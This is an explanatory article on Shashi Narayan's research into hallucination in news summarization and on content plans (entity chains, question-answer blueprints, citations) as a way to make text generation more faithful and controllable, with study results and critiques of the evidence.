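# Shashi Narayan's research on planning as a way to faithful and controllable text generation

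## What did Narayan find in 2020, and why did he turn to planning?

Natural language generation is the branch of artificial intelligence that makes computers write. Much of it is conditional generation, in which a program turns an input, such as a news article or a table of sports statistics, into a text, such as a summary or a match report. Neural networks do this fluently, but they also produce statements that the input does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Shashi Narayan, a research scientist at Google and later Google DeepMind, helped measure how common hallucinations are in news summaries, and later argued that a model should write a plan before it writes the text. According to his homepage, *Shashi Narayan*, he came to Google after a doctorate in Nancy with Claire Gardent and a period at Edinburgh with Shay Cohen and Mirella Lapata.

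### Faithful and factual

A text is faithful if the input supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. A text can have either property without the other. For example, a summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but not factual, while one that adds the year of an election when the article omits it is unfaithful even if the year is right.

Standard training measures neither property. The developer collects inputs x, each with a reference text y by a human writer, and adjusts the model to give the reference as high a probability as possible, word by word:

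log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Each term is the model's log-probability for the next word of the reference, given the input and the words before it. No term depends on whether x supports yₜ. If the reference contains "2016" and the article never mentions a year, the model scores better by assigning "2016" a higher probability, and it will keep generating unsupported years for articles outside the training data.

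How much this matters depends on the references. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) built the XSum dataset from 226,711 BBC articles published from 2010 to 2017. A BBC article often opens with a sentence that sums up the story, typically written by the article's author. The team used this sentence as the summary and the rest of the article as the input. They wanted a task on which copying fails, because on older news datasets a program could do well by repeating the article's first few sentences. In XSum, 83% of the two-word sequences and about 36% of the words in the reference summaries don't appear in the article, compared with 17% of the words in a similar dataset from CNN. But a journalist who gives someone's full name and title in the opening sentence has little reason to repeat them later, so the input may lack facts that the reference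 contains.

### The 2020 study

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked how often summarizers trained on XSum hallucinate, and whether what they add is at least true. (Joshua Maynez and Narayan contributed equally.) They drew 500 articles at random from the test set and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, the BBC's own and the output of four systems:

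- PTGEN, a recurrent network that can copy words straight out of the article;
- TCONVS2S, the convolutional network that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata had published together with XSum;
- TRANS2S, a Transformer that starts training from random weights;
- BERTS2S, a Transformer that starts from the weights of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text.

Narayan had co-written the papers behind the dataset and three of these four systems, so the study largely evaluated his own work. The team also tested a GPT-based system, but left it out of the human evaluation after it scored poorly on automatic metrics.

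After two pilot rounds, three annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs. They marked every span of the summary that the article did not support, labeling it an intrinsic hallucination if it distorted what the article said or an extrinsic hallucination if it added something the article did not contain. Paraphrases and sound inferences did not count as either.

The paper's example is an article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and whose main rival was likely to be Labour's Sadiq Khan. TRANS2S produced a sentence about "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination because it combines Khan and the mayoralty, which both appear in the article, into a claim the article doesn't support. In PTGEN's summary, a "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" became mayor. This hallucination is extrinsic because "Nigel" doesn't appear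 in the article. The GPT system dated the election to 2016, which is also extrinsic because the article gives no year. The date is correct, however, and the BBC's own summary includes it. The GPT sentence also got the candidate's name wrong, calling him "Zac Goldwin".

A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words. The table below gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each source, except in the last column, which gives the share of hallucinated summaries that were factual.

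| Source of the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Hallucinated but factual | Factual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 | 3% |
| TCONVS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 | 7% |
| TRANS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 | 6% |
| BERTS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 | 11% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not assessed | not assessed |

Between 73.1% and 79.3% of the system summaries contained a hallucination. These figures are, if anything, low, because the counting rule required all three annotators to agree. Annotators marked at least one span in 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries (93%).

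In the last row, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries count as hallucinated by the same rule, a higher share than for BERTS2S. The team presumed that the human summaries were true and left them out of the check for truth. The journalists had added background, which became unsupported content when the first sentence was separated from the article to serve as its summary. The systems therefore learned much of their extrinsic hallucination from their references. But every system also had at least twice the human rate of intrinsic hallucination, which was 7.4%, and the difference between the human summaries and each system was statistically significant. Copying gave PTGEN the lowest extrinsic rate of all, but it also had the highest intrinsic rate, because a network can copy the right words and still join them into a false statement.

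Maynez and colleagues argued that if hallucination is a problem for one-sentence summaries, it must also be one for longer summaries, which are harder. They are surely right that the problem exists elsewhere, but the size of the XSum figures depends heavily on the dataset itself. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites Falke and colleagues' analysis of three other systems, which found hallucinated content in 25% of summaries. The "more than 70%" figure applies to models trained on XSum's reference summaries and should not be treated as a general rate.

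### How much of it was true?

In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the hallucinated system summaries were true. The paper's main claim is that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Its table supports this for the four systems combined, with 20.4 out of every 306.2 hallucinated summaries factual, or about 7%. For BERTS2S, the best system, the share is 7.8 out of 73.1, or about 11%, so the paper's separate claim of "over 90%" for that system is slightly too high.

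The unit of counting matters more than the rounding, because annotators judged whole summaries and passed one only if they found support for everything in it. The GPT sentence about Goldsmith would have failed because of "Goldwin", even though its "2016" was correct. The figure therefore means that few hallucinated summaries were entirely true, but it doesn't show how many of the individual additions were true. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) came closer to measuring that in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They took 800 summaries that BART, a newer pretrained model, wrote of XSum articles, and labeled each of the 2,838 names, dates and numbers in them. Leaving aside 55 intrinsic cases, they found 441 hallucinated entities that were true and 421 that were false or that they could not confirm. In one example, the article mentions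 only "Mr Juncker", while the summary says "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

About half of the unsupported names that Cao and colleagues counted were true, compared with the earlier study's figure of 7%. Part of the gap is presumably due to the better model, and part to the smaller unit, which keeps a true name from being counted as false when it appears with a false one. Cao and colleagues also looked only at entities, not at invented events or relations. Still, by their count, a method that removes every unsupported name from an XSum summary will remove roughly one true name for each doubtful one, so a remedy has to tell the two apart.

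Maynez and colleagues noted that the field had no consensus on whether a summary may add true information that is not in the document. They sided with those who allow it, writing that hallucinations "are acceptable if they lead to better summaries" that are factual given the document and background knowledge. Narayan's later work on plans is stricter in practice, because its drop step deletes from a plan whatever the input does not support, even if it is true.

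### Which automatic scores notice hallucination?

Human annotation is slow and expensive, so the team also tested whether a program could detect these errors. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, measures word overlap with the human reference and detects them poorly. The sentence that wrongly called Nigel Goldsmith mayor of London scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, higher than the TRANS2S (35.3) and GPT (42.4) summaries of the same article.

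To compute an entailment score, a classifier reads the article and the summary and estimates the probability that the article supports the summary, without using a human-written reference. The team trained the classifier on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs, which is not an ideal match for whole articles. They also tried question answering. One model generated questions and answers from the summary, another answered the questions from the article, and the summary scored higher when the answers matched.

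They then compared each score with the annotators' judgments using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Entailment correlated best with faithfulness, at 0.431, followed by ROUGE-1 at 0.197 and question answering at 0.044. All three correlated less with factuality, with entailment at 0.264.

The failure of question answering has a simple cause. TCONVS2S produced a garbled summary in which a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". From this the question generator made "What type of mine has collapsed?", with the answer "coal", and the article gave the same answer. The question had missed the faulty part of the sentence. (Question-answer pairs would return a few years later, as the material of Narayan's plans.)

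Entailment clearly did best in this comparison, and later experiments on planning have relied on it. But its correlation of 0.431 is moderate. Squared, it accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in the ranks, so human readers can still often disagree with a good entailment score. The team also pointed out that the metric is easy to game, because a system that returns the first sentence of the article is always faithful but may be useless. They therefore recommended using entailment alongside ROUGE.

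The study came closest to a remedy by selecting among the four systems' summaries, keeping the one with the highest entailment score for each article. Of the selected summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BERTS2S alone, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.42 to 35.93. Training the classifier further on the annotators' labels raised the faithful share only to 31.7%, though it recovered some of the lost ROUGE. Selection cannot do better than the best candidate, and often all four were bad. The gain was small, but it came from checking finished summaries, without any planning. Anyone who credits a plan with better faithfulness therefore has to rule out that a check like this caused the improvement.

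Beyond this the paper offered no cure. Its stated purpose was to understand hallucination, and planning does not come up as a solution.

### The argument for planning

Narayan argued for plans in a talk, "Learning from Past: Bringing Planning Back to Neural Generators". He gave it as a keynote at NewSum (2021), a summarization workshop, on 10 November 2021, and again at Cambridge on 25 February 2022, with the same abstract (Narayan, 2022).

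The past in the title is the kind of system that Ehud Reiter and Dale described in the 1990s. These programs first selected and ordered the facts to report, then distributed them over sentences, and chose the final wording last. In Narayan's account they were "inherently grounded and controllable, thanks to a planning stage", which ordered the information and tied the text to the plan. Neural systems then advanced the field "beyond our imagination", but lost grounding and control. An ordinary neural summarizer goes directly from the article to the words, with no plan in between that anyone could read or change. In his view, bringing back the plan would make generators "more grounded, controllable, inspectable and trustworthy".

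These claims need different evidence. A plan almost by definition makes a system easier to inspect and control, provided the text follows it. A user can read a short plan, strike out an item, and have the model write from what remains. Faithfulness is harder to establish, because the abstract describes text grounded in the plan, and a text can follow its plan closely and still be unfaithful to the source if the plan itself contains a hallucination.

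The old systems avoided this difficulty because they selected their plans from the input. A rule-based planner for match reports picks entries from a table of statistics, so it cannot pick one that is not there. A news article has no such table, so a neural model that plans a summary has to generate the plan as text, with the same training on the same references that led it to write "Nigel Goldsmith". The history therefore supports the argument only in part. It shows that plans selected from the input keep a text close to its source, but not what happens when the model writes the plan freely. The 2020 study documents the loss that Narayan was complaining about, but it doesn't settle this question either, because none of its systems had a plan.

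### Before and beside the diagnosis

Narayan's path to planning began before his 2020 findings on hallucination. The dates in *Shashi Narayan*, dblp's bibliography of his papers, show that he had worked with structures between input and text since his doctorate. On his homepage, he lists general frameworks for "generation from underlying meaning representation" as a research aim.

The clearest early case is sentence simplification. Narayan and Gardent (2014), in *Hybrid Simplification using Deep Semantics and Machine Translation*, began with a parser that turns a complex sentence into a graph of its events and the people and things involved in them. Their example is a long sentence on Peter Higgs, who in 1964 published a paper describing the Higgs mechanism, which in turn predicted a new boson. The program splits the graph into two parts, one around the event of publishing and one around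 the event of predicting. It deletes minor branches, such as the name of the journal, but never the agent or patient of an event, since without these the sentence would lose its sense. A statistical translation model then turns what is left into plainer English: "published" becomes "wrote" and the boson becomes an "elementary particle". Formally, the program looks for the simple sentence s that maximizes

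p(s′ | D) · p(s′ | s) · p(s)

where D is the graph and s′ the intermediate text after splitting and deletion. The first factor scores the operations on the graph, the second the translation, and the third the fluency of the result.

The graph is an analysis of the input, so it is not yet a content plan in the later sense. The order of work is still the same as in the drop step, with the structure edited first and the text generated from what remains. In 2014, deletion was meant to shorten sentences, and checking them against a source came later.

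Narayan had also worked on a remedy for hallucination before the 2020 study appeared, and it contained no plan at all. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, wrote one-sentence biographies from the fact boxes of Wikipedia articles. They suspected that a model hallucinates when it produces a content word without attending to the source, and so they gave each word a confidence score

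C = A + (1 − A) · P

in which A, between 0 and 1, measures how far the source contributed to the word, and P is the probability of the word according to a language model designed to capture stock phrases and not the facts of the source. Words like "born" and "is" get a high score through P, and a date copied from the box gets one through A. A word with neither kind of support scores low. During training the method tends to skip such words in the references, so that the model does not practice inventing them. The box for one Frank Lino held his birth date, his birthplace and a caption about an FBI surveillance photo. A standard model made him "an American criminal defense attorney"; he was in fact a captain in the Bonanno crime family. The new model stopped at "is an American", which is faithful and tells the reader very little.

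Narayan's work on planning in the full sense began in the same year as the hallucination study, but for other reasons. In *Stepwise Extractive Summarization and Planning with Structured Transformers*, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2020) wanted to handle long inputs and avoid repetition. Their model builds a plan one item at a time, basing each choice on both the input and the items already chosen. For news, the items are sentences from the article, and the finished plan is the summary. For basketball reports, the items are marks for sentence breaks and entries from a table that averages 628 records per game. A separate model then turns the plan into prose.

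This is very close to the old architecture, with a neural network in each stage, and the planner can choose only what the table contains. On the usual automatic measure, 98.87% of the facts that a program extracted from the reports agreed with the table, compared with 94.35% for the best comparable earlier system. Human judges rated the stronger version's reports the most informative of all those compared, including the human-written ones, but also the least readable. Narayan and colleagues blamed the model that wrote the sentences, which favored sentences packed with statistics and tended to hallucinate when the plan gave it fewer entries, even though every entry came from the table.

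## How do entity chains work, and did planning alone reduce hallucination?

In 2021, Narayan and five co-authors published FROST, a system that writes its own plan for summarizing a news article. The plan is an entity chain, an ordered list of the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention. For a summary about two footballers, the chain might start with Chelsea and Eden Hazard, mark the end of the first sentence, and continue with Santi Cazorla, Arsenal and Burnley.

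### Writing the chain first

Nobody has to write these plans by hand. Before training, a program finds the entities in each reference summary and puts them in front of it, with one marker before the chain and another before the summary. A single decoder, the part of the network that generates text, then learns to produce the whole sequence from the document d, first the chain c and then the summary s:

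p(c, s | d) = p(c | d) · p(s | c, d)

The first factor covers the choice of entities, and the second covers the writing of the summary, when the decoder can refer to both the chain and the article. The FROST team started from PEGASUS, a Google summarizer pretrained to restore sentences removed from documents. They added chains to both this pretraining and the later training on summaries.

The model learns to reuse the entities in c when it writes s because the two always agree in the training data, where the program took each chain from the summary itself. But nothing forces s to match c. *A Well-Composed Text is Half Done! Composition Sampling for Diverse Conditional Generation* (Narayan, Simões and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the chain correctly contains "Anna Pavlovna" but the summary that follows is about "Anna Petrovna".

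The first factor has a more serious weakness. The chains come from the same reference summaries, so they include the journalists' unsupported additions. With planning, the hallucination then appears earlier, in the chain, where a person or a program can find it before the summary is written.

### Filtering and the drop step

The FROST team used the chains against hallucination in two ways. The first was to filter the training data, removing every example whose reference summary names an entity that the article does not contain, so that the model trains less on producing unsupported names. This filtering requires a list of entities but not a model that plans. In the same year, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, also found that filtering the training data alone reduces entity hallucination. Additional training tasks,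 one of which had the model generate entities and summary together, brought further gains on their entity metrics.

The drop step comes later, when the trained model summarizes a new article. The model writes a chain, and a program deletes anything in it that does not occur in the article. The decoder must then write the summary starting from the edited chain, c_drop, according to p(s | c_drop, d). Unlike filtering, this step needs a plan, because an ordinary summarizer produces nothing to edit before the text is finished.

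### What each part contributed

The clearest test used the harder part of the XSum test set, where each reference summary names at least one entity missing from the article. The table gives entity precision, which is the share of entities in the generated summaries that also appear in the article, and the average faithfulness score from human judges, who rated summaries of 50 documents from each test set.

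| Version | Entity precision | Human faithfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.361 | 3.15 |
| Pretrained planner | 0.357 | 3.31 |
| Planner with drop step | 0.746 | 3.53 |
| Planner with drop step and filtered training data | 0.826 | 3.85 |

Planning alone did not change entity precision, but adding the drop step doubled it. Some of that increase is built in, because the drop step and the metric both check whether an entity occurs in the article. The human scores are better evidence, and they rise more gradually, by 0.16 with the plan, another 0.22 with the drop step and another 0.32 with filtering. Precision rose only to 0.746, even though the edited plans contained only words from the article, so most of the remaining unsupported entities must have entered while the model was writing the summary.

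If the scores of individual summaries vary by about one point, the standard error of a difference between two averages over fifty documents is about 0.2. By this rough estimate, the gains of 0.16 from planning and 0.22 from the drop step alone could easily be chance, but the total gain of 0.70 is unlikely to be. Narayan drew the same conclusion about planning, writing on one of his FROST slides that "Planning Itself Does not Help with Faithfulness".

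Narayan and colleagues later had judges rate these models again on a four-point scale, using 50 difficult articles from each of two datasets. On XSum, the averages were 2.52 without a plan, 2.63 with one and 2.78 with the drop step. On CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries stay closer to the article, they were 3.78, 3.74 and 3.94. The plan alone helped slightly on XSum and hurt slightly on CNN/DailyMail, while the drop step helped on both.

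A later experiment by another team, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025), suggests why a plan doesn't help by itself. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, they trained a small language model to list a story's main events before summarizing it, then checked the plans against the stories and the summaries against the plans. The summaries covered 92% of the points in their plans, but the stories supported only 74% of the summaries' claims, compared with 75% for a model without plans. The plans contained hallucinations as often as the summaries did. The percentages are rough because they come from only five stories, and the plans listed events rather than entities, but the result is what one would expect if the text follows the plan and the plan is no more reliable than the text.

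### The Walsall transfer

An XSum article about a football transfer shows what the drop step can and cannot catch. The article reports that Leahy, a 24-year-old left-back, is joining Walsall from Falkirk on a free transfer, but it never gives his first name or the length of his contract. The BBC's opening sentence, which serves as the reference summary, names him as Luke Leahy and says he signed for two years.

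Without a plan, PEGASUS gave Leahy the first name Paddy and a three-year deal. FROST planned "Walsall", "Falkirk", "Liam Leahy" and "two", then wrote, "Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal." So the plan alone replaced one invented first name with another. The drop step then deleted "Liam" and "two" from the chain, since neither occurs in the article. The model used the edited chain to write, "Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer," which the article fully supports.

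The model trained on filtered data did worse here, as it still wrote that Walsall had paid an "undisclosed fee", which contradicts the article. No check on entities can prevent this error, because neither "undisclosed fee" nor "free transfer" is a name, a date or a number, and neither appears in a chain. Entity checks also can't prevent false relations between real entities. For example, the sentence in the 2020 study that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London would pass the drop step, since the article mentions both Khan and London.

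### What the drop step costs

The drop step deleted both "Liam", which was wrong, and "two", which was right, because it checks whether a word appears in the article, not whether it is true. In another chain for the same article, it cut "Scottish Championship" to "Scottish", although Falkirk did play in the Scottish Championship.

On the harder XSum set, the drop step reduced the entity overlap between generated and reference summaries from 52.12 to 33.68. Some of the lost matches were surely lucky guesses, but readers would still have had more correct names and numbers without this step. Narayan and colleagues report that ROUGE-L, which measures the longest shared sequence of words, fell from 39.76 to 37.20 on the full XSum test set. It fell only from 42.01 to 41.99 on CNN/DailyMail, where most of the reference's entities are in the article.

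The drop step conflicts with the 2020 study, in which Maynez and colleagues defended allowing true additions, using the example of a sports report that draws on knowledge of the game. The step is still a sensible rule if the program cannot check facts.

Cao and colleagues tried to separate true additions from false ones. They compared an entity's probability given only the rest of the summary with its probability given the source article as well. They expected the article to raise the probability of a true entity, even one it does not mention, but to have little effect on a false one. A classifier using these two probabilities and a check for whether the entity occurs in the article was 91% accurate at judging whether an entity was factual, compared with 81% for a baseline using only word overlap with the article. For the separate task of spotting hallucinated entities, however, the overlap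 baseline was almost as good as the classifier, at 92.9% against 93.1%. The drop step relies on much the same check, so it is probably quite accurate at finding unsupported entities. Its main limitation is that it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

### Sampling plans instead of words

Narayan and colleagues also used entity chains to produce several different summaries of one article. Beam search, the usual way to write a single summary, keeps a handful of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the best finished one, but it gives little variety. Nucleus sampling gives more because it draws each token at random from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%. However, one bad draw can ruin a sentence, as when nucleus sampling produced "Sportsmail's hovercraft reporters" for an article about Hazard and Cazorla.

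Their method, Composition Sampling, uses randomness only for the plan. It draws a chain by nucleus sampling and then uses beam search to find the most probable summary given that chain and the article. The drop step, if included, comes between the two. The summaries should then differ in what they mention, without random choices in the wording.

The paper argues that a chain is safer to sample than a summary, because the negative log-probability of the Hazard and Cazorla reference is 46.95 for the chain and 121.18 for the summary written without one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chain is much shorter and every token adds to the total. The results below are better evidence. Judges scored faithfulness from 1 to 4, and on XSum they also scored diversity on the same scale. EDNA is an automatic score that combines the entailment score with a measure of how little the summaries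 entail one another, so it is higher for sets that are both faithful and varied.

| Method | XSum faithfulness | XSum diversity | XSum EDNA | CNN/DailyMail faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail EDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling, no plan | 2.00 | 3.11 | 0.30 | 3.08 | 0.70 |
| Nucleus sampling of plan and text | 2.11 | 3.08 | 0.27 | 3.08 | 0.66 |
| Composition Sampling | 2.37 | 2.73 | 0.30 | 3.45 | 0.66 |
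| Composition Sampling with drop step | 2.75 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 3.89 | 0.78 |

The first two rows also test planning alone, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Differences between the other rows were significant at p < 0.01 for both faithfulness and diversity. Writing the text by beam search made it more faithful, and the drop step increased faithfulness further, almost to the level of the best single summaries (2.78 and 3.94). On EDNA, Composition Sampling beat ordinary nucleus sampling only when it included the drop step.

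The Walsall article shows why the drop step also reduces diversity. Each of the five sampled chains gave the player Leahy a different first name (Rory, Liam, Wade, Todd and Greg). When the model sampled the text as well, it added a "season-long loan" and an "undisclosed fee". Beam search, starting from the same five chains, avoided both errors but kept all five first names. Much of the variety among the summaries had consisted of different hallucinations, so two of the five became identical once the drop step removed the names.

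### Plans across languages

So far the evidence is that a plan helps when something checks it. The main exception in this line of work is *μPLAN* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023), which used entity chains to summarize articles written in one language for readers of another. Its training data came from Wikipedia in English, Czech, German and French, with an article's opening paragraph as the summary and the rest as the input.

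A name can differ between languages, so the plan should identify the entity and not just a string of letters. The team took the hyperlinked entities in the opening paragraph and looked up each one in Wikidata, a database that gives every entity a language-neutral number, to get its standard name in both languages, for example "Southern California" and "Südkalifornien". The model learned to write these pairs of names first and then the summary, with no drop step.

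For summaries of English articles in all four languages, planning raised the average entailment score from 41.77 to 47.39 and ROUGE-L from 37.56 to 38.30. The entailment score rose for every language, but French accounted for much of the gain, rising from 40.83 to 52.72. Bilingual judges also compared 100 pairs of summaries for each of the three foreign languages. They rated the planned summary more accurate, meaning better supported by the article, in 13.3% of comparisons and less accurate in 7.0%, with ties in the rest. This difference is small but statistically significant.

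On summaries from the other languages into English, μPLAN again scored higher than the model without a plan (43.00 against 37.43). It scored lower than a system that first translated the article into English and then summarized it (48.88). Huot and colleagues suspect that the entailment classifier favors this system because the classifier then compares English with English.

Planning alone did improve faithfulness here, but the reason isn't obvious. Better translation of names can't be the whole explanation, since the score also rose for English summaries of English articles, and plans with names only in the source language did just as well (47.72). The order of the entities contributed little, since shuffling them during training lowered the score only to 46.25. One possibility, which the experiments don't test, is that hyperlinks pick out the important entities, which the body of an article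 is more likely to mention than the incidental dates and numbers in a FROST chain.

Even so, μPLAN could still produce unsupported summaries when its plan was not checked against the article. When the team replaced the model's own plans with plans taken from the reference summaries, ROUGE-L rose to 48.28, but the entailment score fell to 40.83, below that of the model with no plan. The reference summaries were the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which often contain information missing from the rest of the article. In an earlier check, human judges had found support for only 60% to 78% of their sentences. The model followed the reference plans closely, so its summaries included unsupported information too.

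## What changed when plans became questions, and then carried citations?

An entity chain lists the names, dates and numbers in a summary but leaves out how they are related. One example in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022) is a text about the Shelby Mustang, a car that Shelby American built from 1965 to 1968 and Ford built from 1969 to 1970. The chain for this text would contain both companies and all four years, but a model could use every item and still say that Ford built the early cars. In the paper, Narayan and his co-authors replaced the chain with a list of questions and short answers. One question is who built the car from 1969 to 1970, and its answer, "Ford", ties the company to the right years.

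### Making a blueprint

The blueprints used in training come from the reference texts, as the chains did. A program marks possible answers in the reference, such as names and dates, and a question-generation model writes a question for each. This yields far too many pairs, and some are wrong. A second model therefore answers each question from the reference, and the program discards the pair if the two answers differ. For example, it discards a pair that gives "1970" as the last year Shelby American built the car, because the text gives 1968.

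Another filter selects questions about the new information in a clause over questions about its topic. Finally, the program splits the reference into propositions, roughly one for each fact, and keeps at most one pair per proposition. For example, several questions could cover the fact that the Shelby is a variant of the Ford Mustang, but the blueprint needs only one.

These filters compare the question-answer pairs with the reference text, not the source documents, so a blueprint, like an entity chain, can include content from the reference that the sources don't support.

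### Three ways to use it

The team built three models. The end-to-end model writes the whole blueprint and then the whole text. The multitask model learns to write the questions and the text as separate tasks, which keeps each output short. The iterative model plans one sentence with a few question-answer pairs, writes it, and then plans the next.

The table compares the entailment scores of the iterative model and a model without a plan. In AQuaMuSe, models answer search queries from web pages. In WikiCatSum, they write the openings of Wikipedia articles from several documents, and in SummScreen, they write episode recaps from television transcripts.

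| Dataset | No plan | Iterative model |
|---|---|---|
| AQuaMuSe | 82.52 | 84.77 |
| WikiCatSum | 56.11 | 64.37 |
| SummScreen | 8.40 | 20.84 |

The iterative model scored higher on all three datasets without any check on its plans, which is better evidence for planning itself than FROST provided. But the multitask model scored only 52.09 on WikiCatSum, below the plain model, so learning to write questions is evidently not enough. Perhaps a plan helps more when it comes immediately before the sentence it describes.

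The SummScreen gain is the largest and the hardest to interpret. Characters rarely state the plot outright, so a classifier may fail to find support for a correct recap, and 20.84 is still a very low score. Grenander and colleagues later tested question-answer blueprints on SummScreen and on short stories, using the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3.5-mini. They found no significant gain in quality or faithfulness over the same model without a plan. But they used end-to-end and multitask training, so their result doesn't directly contradict the iterative model's. Better plans did help. When they replaced the small model's plans with ones that the larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 had derived from the reference summaries, manually rated faithfulness rose by 6% and coverage of the story's events by 10%.

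Results on tables were no more encouraging. Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, trained models to describe statistical tables in English and several other languages, most of them African. For a small model trained only on English, blueprints raised the score on a learned measure of how well the table supports the text from 0.513 to 0.523. This gain is tiny, and the measure's correlation with human judgment is 0.59. In the multilingual version, the score fell from 0.552 to 0.542 even with translated blueprints. Haussmann blamed errors in the machine-translated questions and models that did not follow their own plans closely.

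### What the human raters judged

The 2022 paper bases its case for better faithfulness on automatic scores. Its three human studies covered text quality, plan quality, and the agreement between text and plan, but none tested whether the source documents supported the text. Agreement with the plan matters for control but is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the plan may be wrong.

The studies of quality did not clearly favor planning either. On AQuaMuSe, annotators preferred the plain model. The informativeness scores in the results table of *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* don't support the claim in its conclusion that the planned texts are more informative.

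One of the paper's example blueprints, about the novelist Abraham Verghese, includes a false claim about the Booker Prize. Anne Enright won the 2007 prize for *The Gathering*, Verghese was not among the nominees, and his novel *Cutting for Stone* did not appear until 2009. The question-answer format makes the error easy to find, since a reader can look up a prize in a minute. But the format did not stop the model from producing the false answer, and a reader still has to check it.

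### Checking and editing the questions

The team also adapted the drop step to blueprints, deleting question-answer pairs whose answers do not occur in the input. *Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) reports that this improved faithfulness further. However, the step does not check the claims made in the question, so a pair that gave "Sadiq Khan" as a former mayor of London would pass even if the input called him the current mayor.

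*Text-Blueprint* describes a web tool that lets a person check the plan. The user types a query, and the tool retrieves documents and shows a blueprint of question-answer pairs next to the summary. The user can then remove pairs, or add questions in a version whose plans contain only questions, and the model rewrites the summary. For the query "Why is the sky blue?", the first pair in the blueprint was wrong. Its answer occurred in the documents, so a simple filter would probably have kept it. Removing the pair also removed its errors from the summary, but the user had to know enough about the sky to spot them.

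Some errors don't appear in the plan. In one of the tool's example summaries, Nicolas Luckner, a French marshal who died in 1794, presents the Statue of Liberty to the American ambassador in 1881. The plan included questions about who received the statue and in what city, but not about who presented it, so someone who checked only the questions would have missed the mistake. After a user added a question about how the statue was transported to New York, the new summary included the fact that it was transported there, but not how. Huot and colleagues expected manual editing to work better than automatic filtering, but left measuring this to future work.

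### Questions copied from the sources

Citations give a reader another way to check a text. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024), Fierro, Amplayo, Narayan and colleagues trained models to answer a query from ten retrieved passages and cite passages after each sentence. The plan now had one question per sentence and no answers, so a sentence could answer its question with an explanation, not just a name or date.

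The researchers compared two kinds of plan. In the first, the model generates its own questions. In the second, a separate model generates questions from each passage in advance, and a program includes at most five per passage in the input. The answering model builds its plan by copying from these questions. For an answer about the pulmonary veins, the training plan starts with a question copied from the fifth passage about what these veins are called, then one from the first about where in the heart they drain, then another from the fifth about the circulation they belong to. The source of each question also suggests which passage to cite.

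Copying partly restores the rule-based planners' practice of selecting a plan from the input. The cited passages answered 97.97% of the copied questions, compared with 92.27% of the generated ones.

The next table shows how well the citations on AQuaMuSe support the sentences they are attached to. Human raters checked the sentences with citations in 50 answers from each model against the cited passages. The automatic score, AutoAIS, is the share of citing sentences that an entailment classifier judges to follow from the passages they cite. The last column gives the entailment score against all the input passages, cited or not.

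| Model | Fully supported, human raters (%) | AutoAIS | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 46.91 | 72.64 | 86.73 |
| Generated questions | 49.41 | 74.16 | 88.05 |
| Copied questions | 58.28 | 74.35 | 88.01 |

Human raters scored the model with copied questions clearly higher than both other models, and the differences were statistically significant. The model with generated questions scored only 2.5 points higher than the one with no plan, a difference too small to rely on with 50 answers. Both automatic scores showed almost no gap between copied and generated questions. AutoAIS scores were also much higher than the raters' scores, possibly because of the training data. An entailment classifier had chosen the citations in the reference answers, so the models were trained to cite passages that such a classifier accepts.

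The plan itself may not have caused the gain from copying. The copying model also received a different input, with questions attached to every passage. Fierro and colleagues did not test a model that received those questions but wrote no plan, so the questions may have helped by showing what each passage was about. The copying model also followed its plans less closely, with individual sentences answering their planned questions 79.97% of the time, compared with 93.64% for the model that generated its own questions. Its statements were still better supported, so close agreement with a plan cannot explain the improvement.

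A further test separated the effect of the plan from the effect of checking it. The team took the model that generated its own questions, deleted every question that the passages could not answer, and had the model write from the rest. This raised AutoAIS from 74.16 to 81.25, a gain of 7.09 points on top of the 1.52 from adding the plan, while ROUGE-L barely changed (63.49 to 63.12). The check also suited questions better than the 2022 drop step did, because a classifier took the whole question as input and predicted whether a passage answered it. Human raters did not judge the filtered version, so this gain rests on the automatic score.

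### Where to put the citation

The team also tried attaching citations to the generated questions in the plan instead of to the sentences of the text. The cited passages then answered slightly more of the questions (93.67%, up from 92.27%), but AutoAIS fell from 74.16 to 61.49. When the questions were copied rather than generated, inferring citations from each question's source caused a similar drop in AutoAIS, from 74.35 to 63.79.

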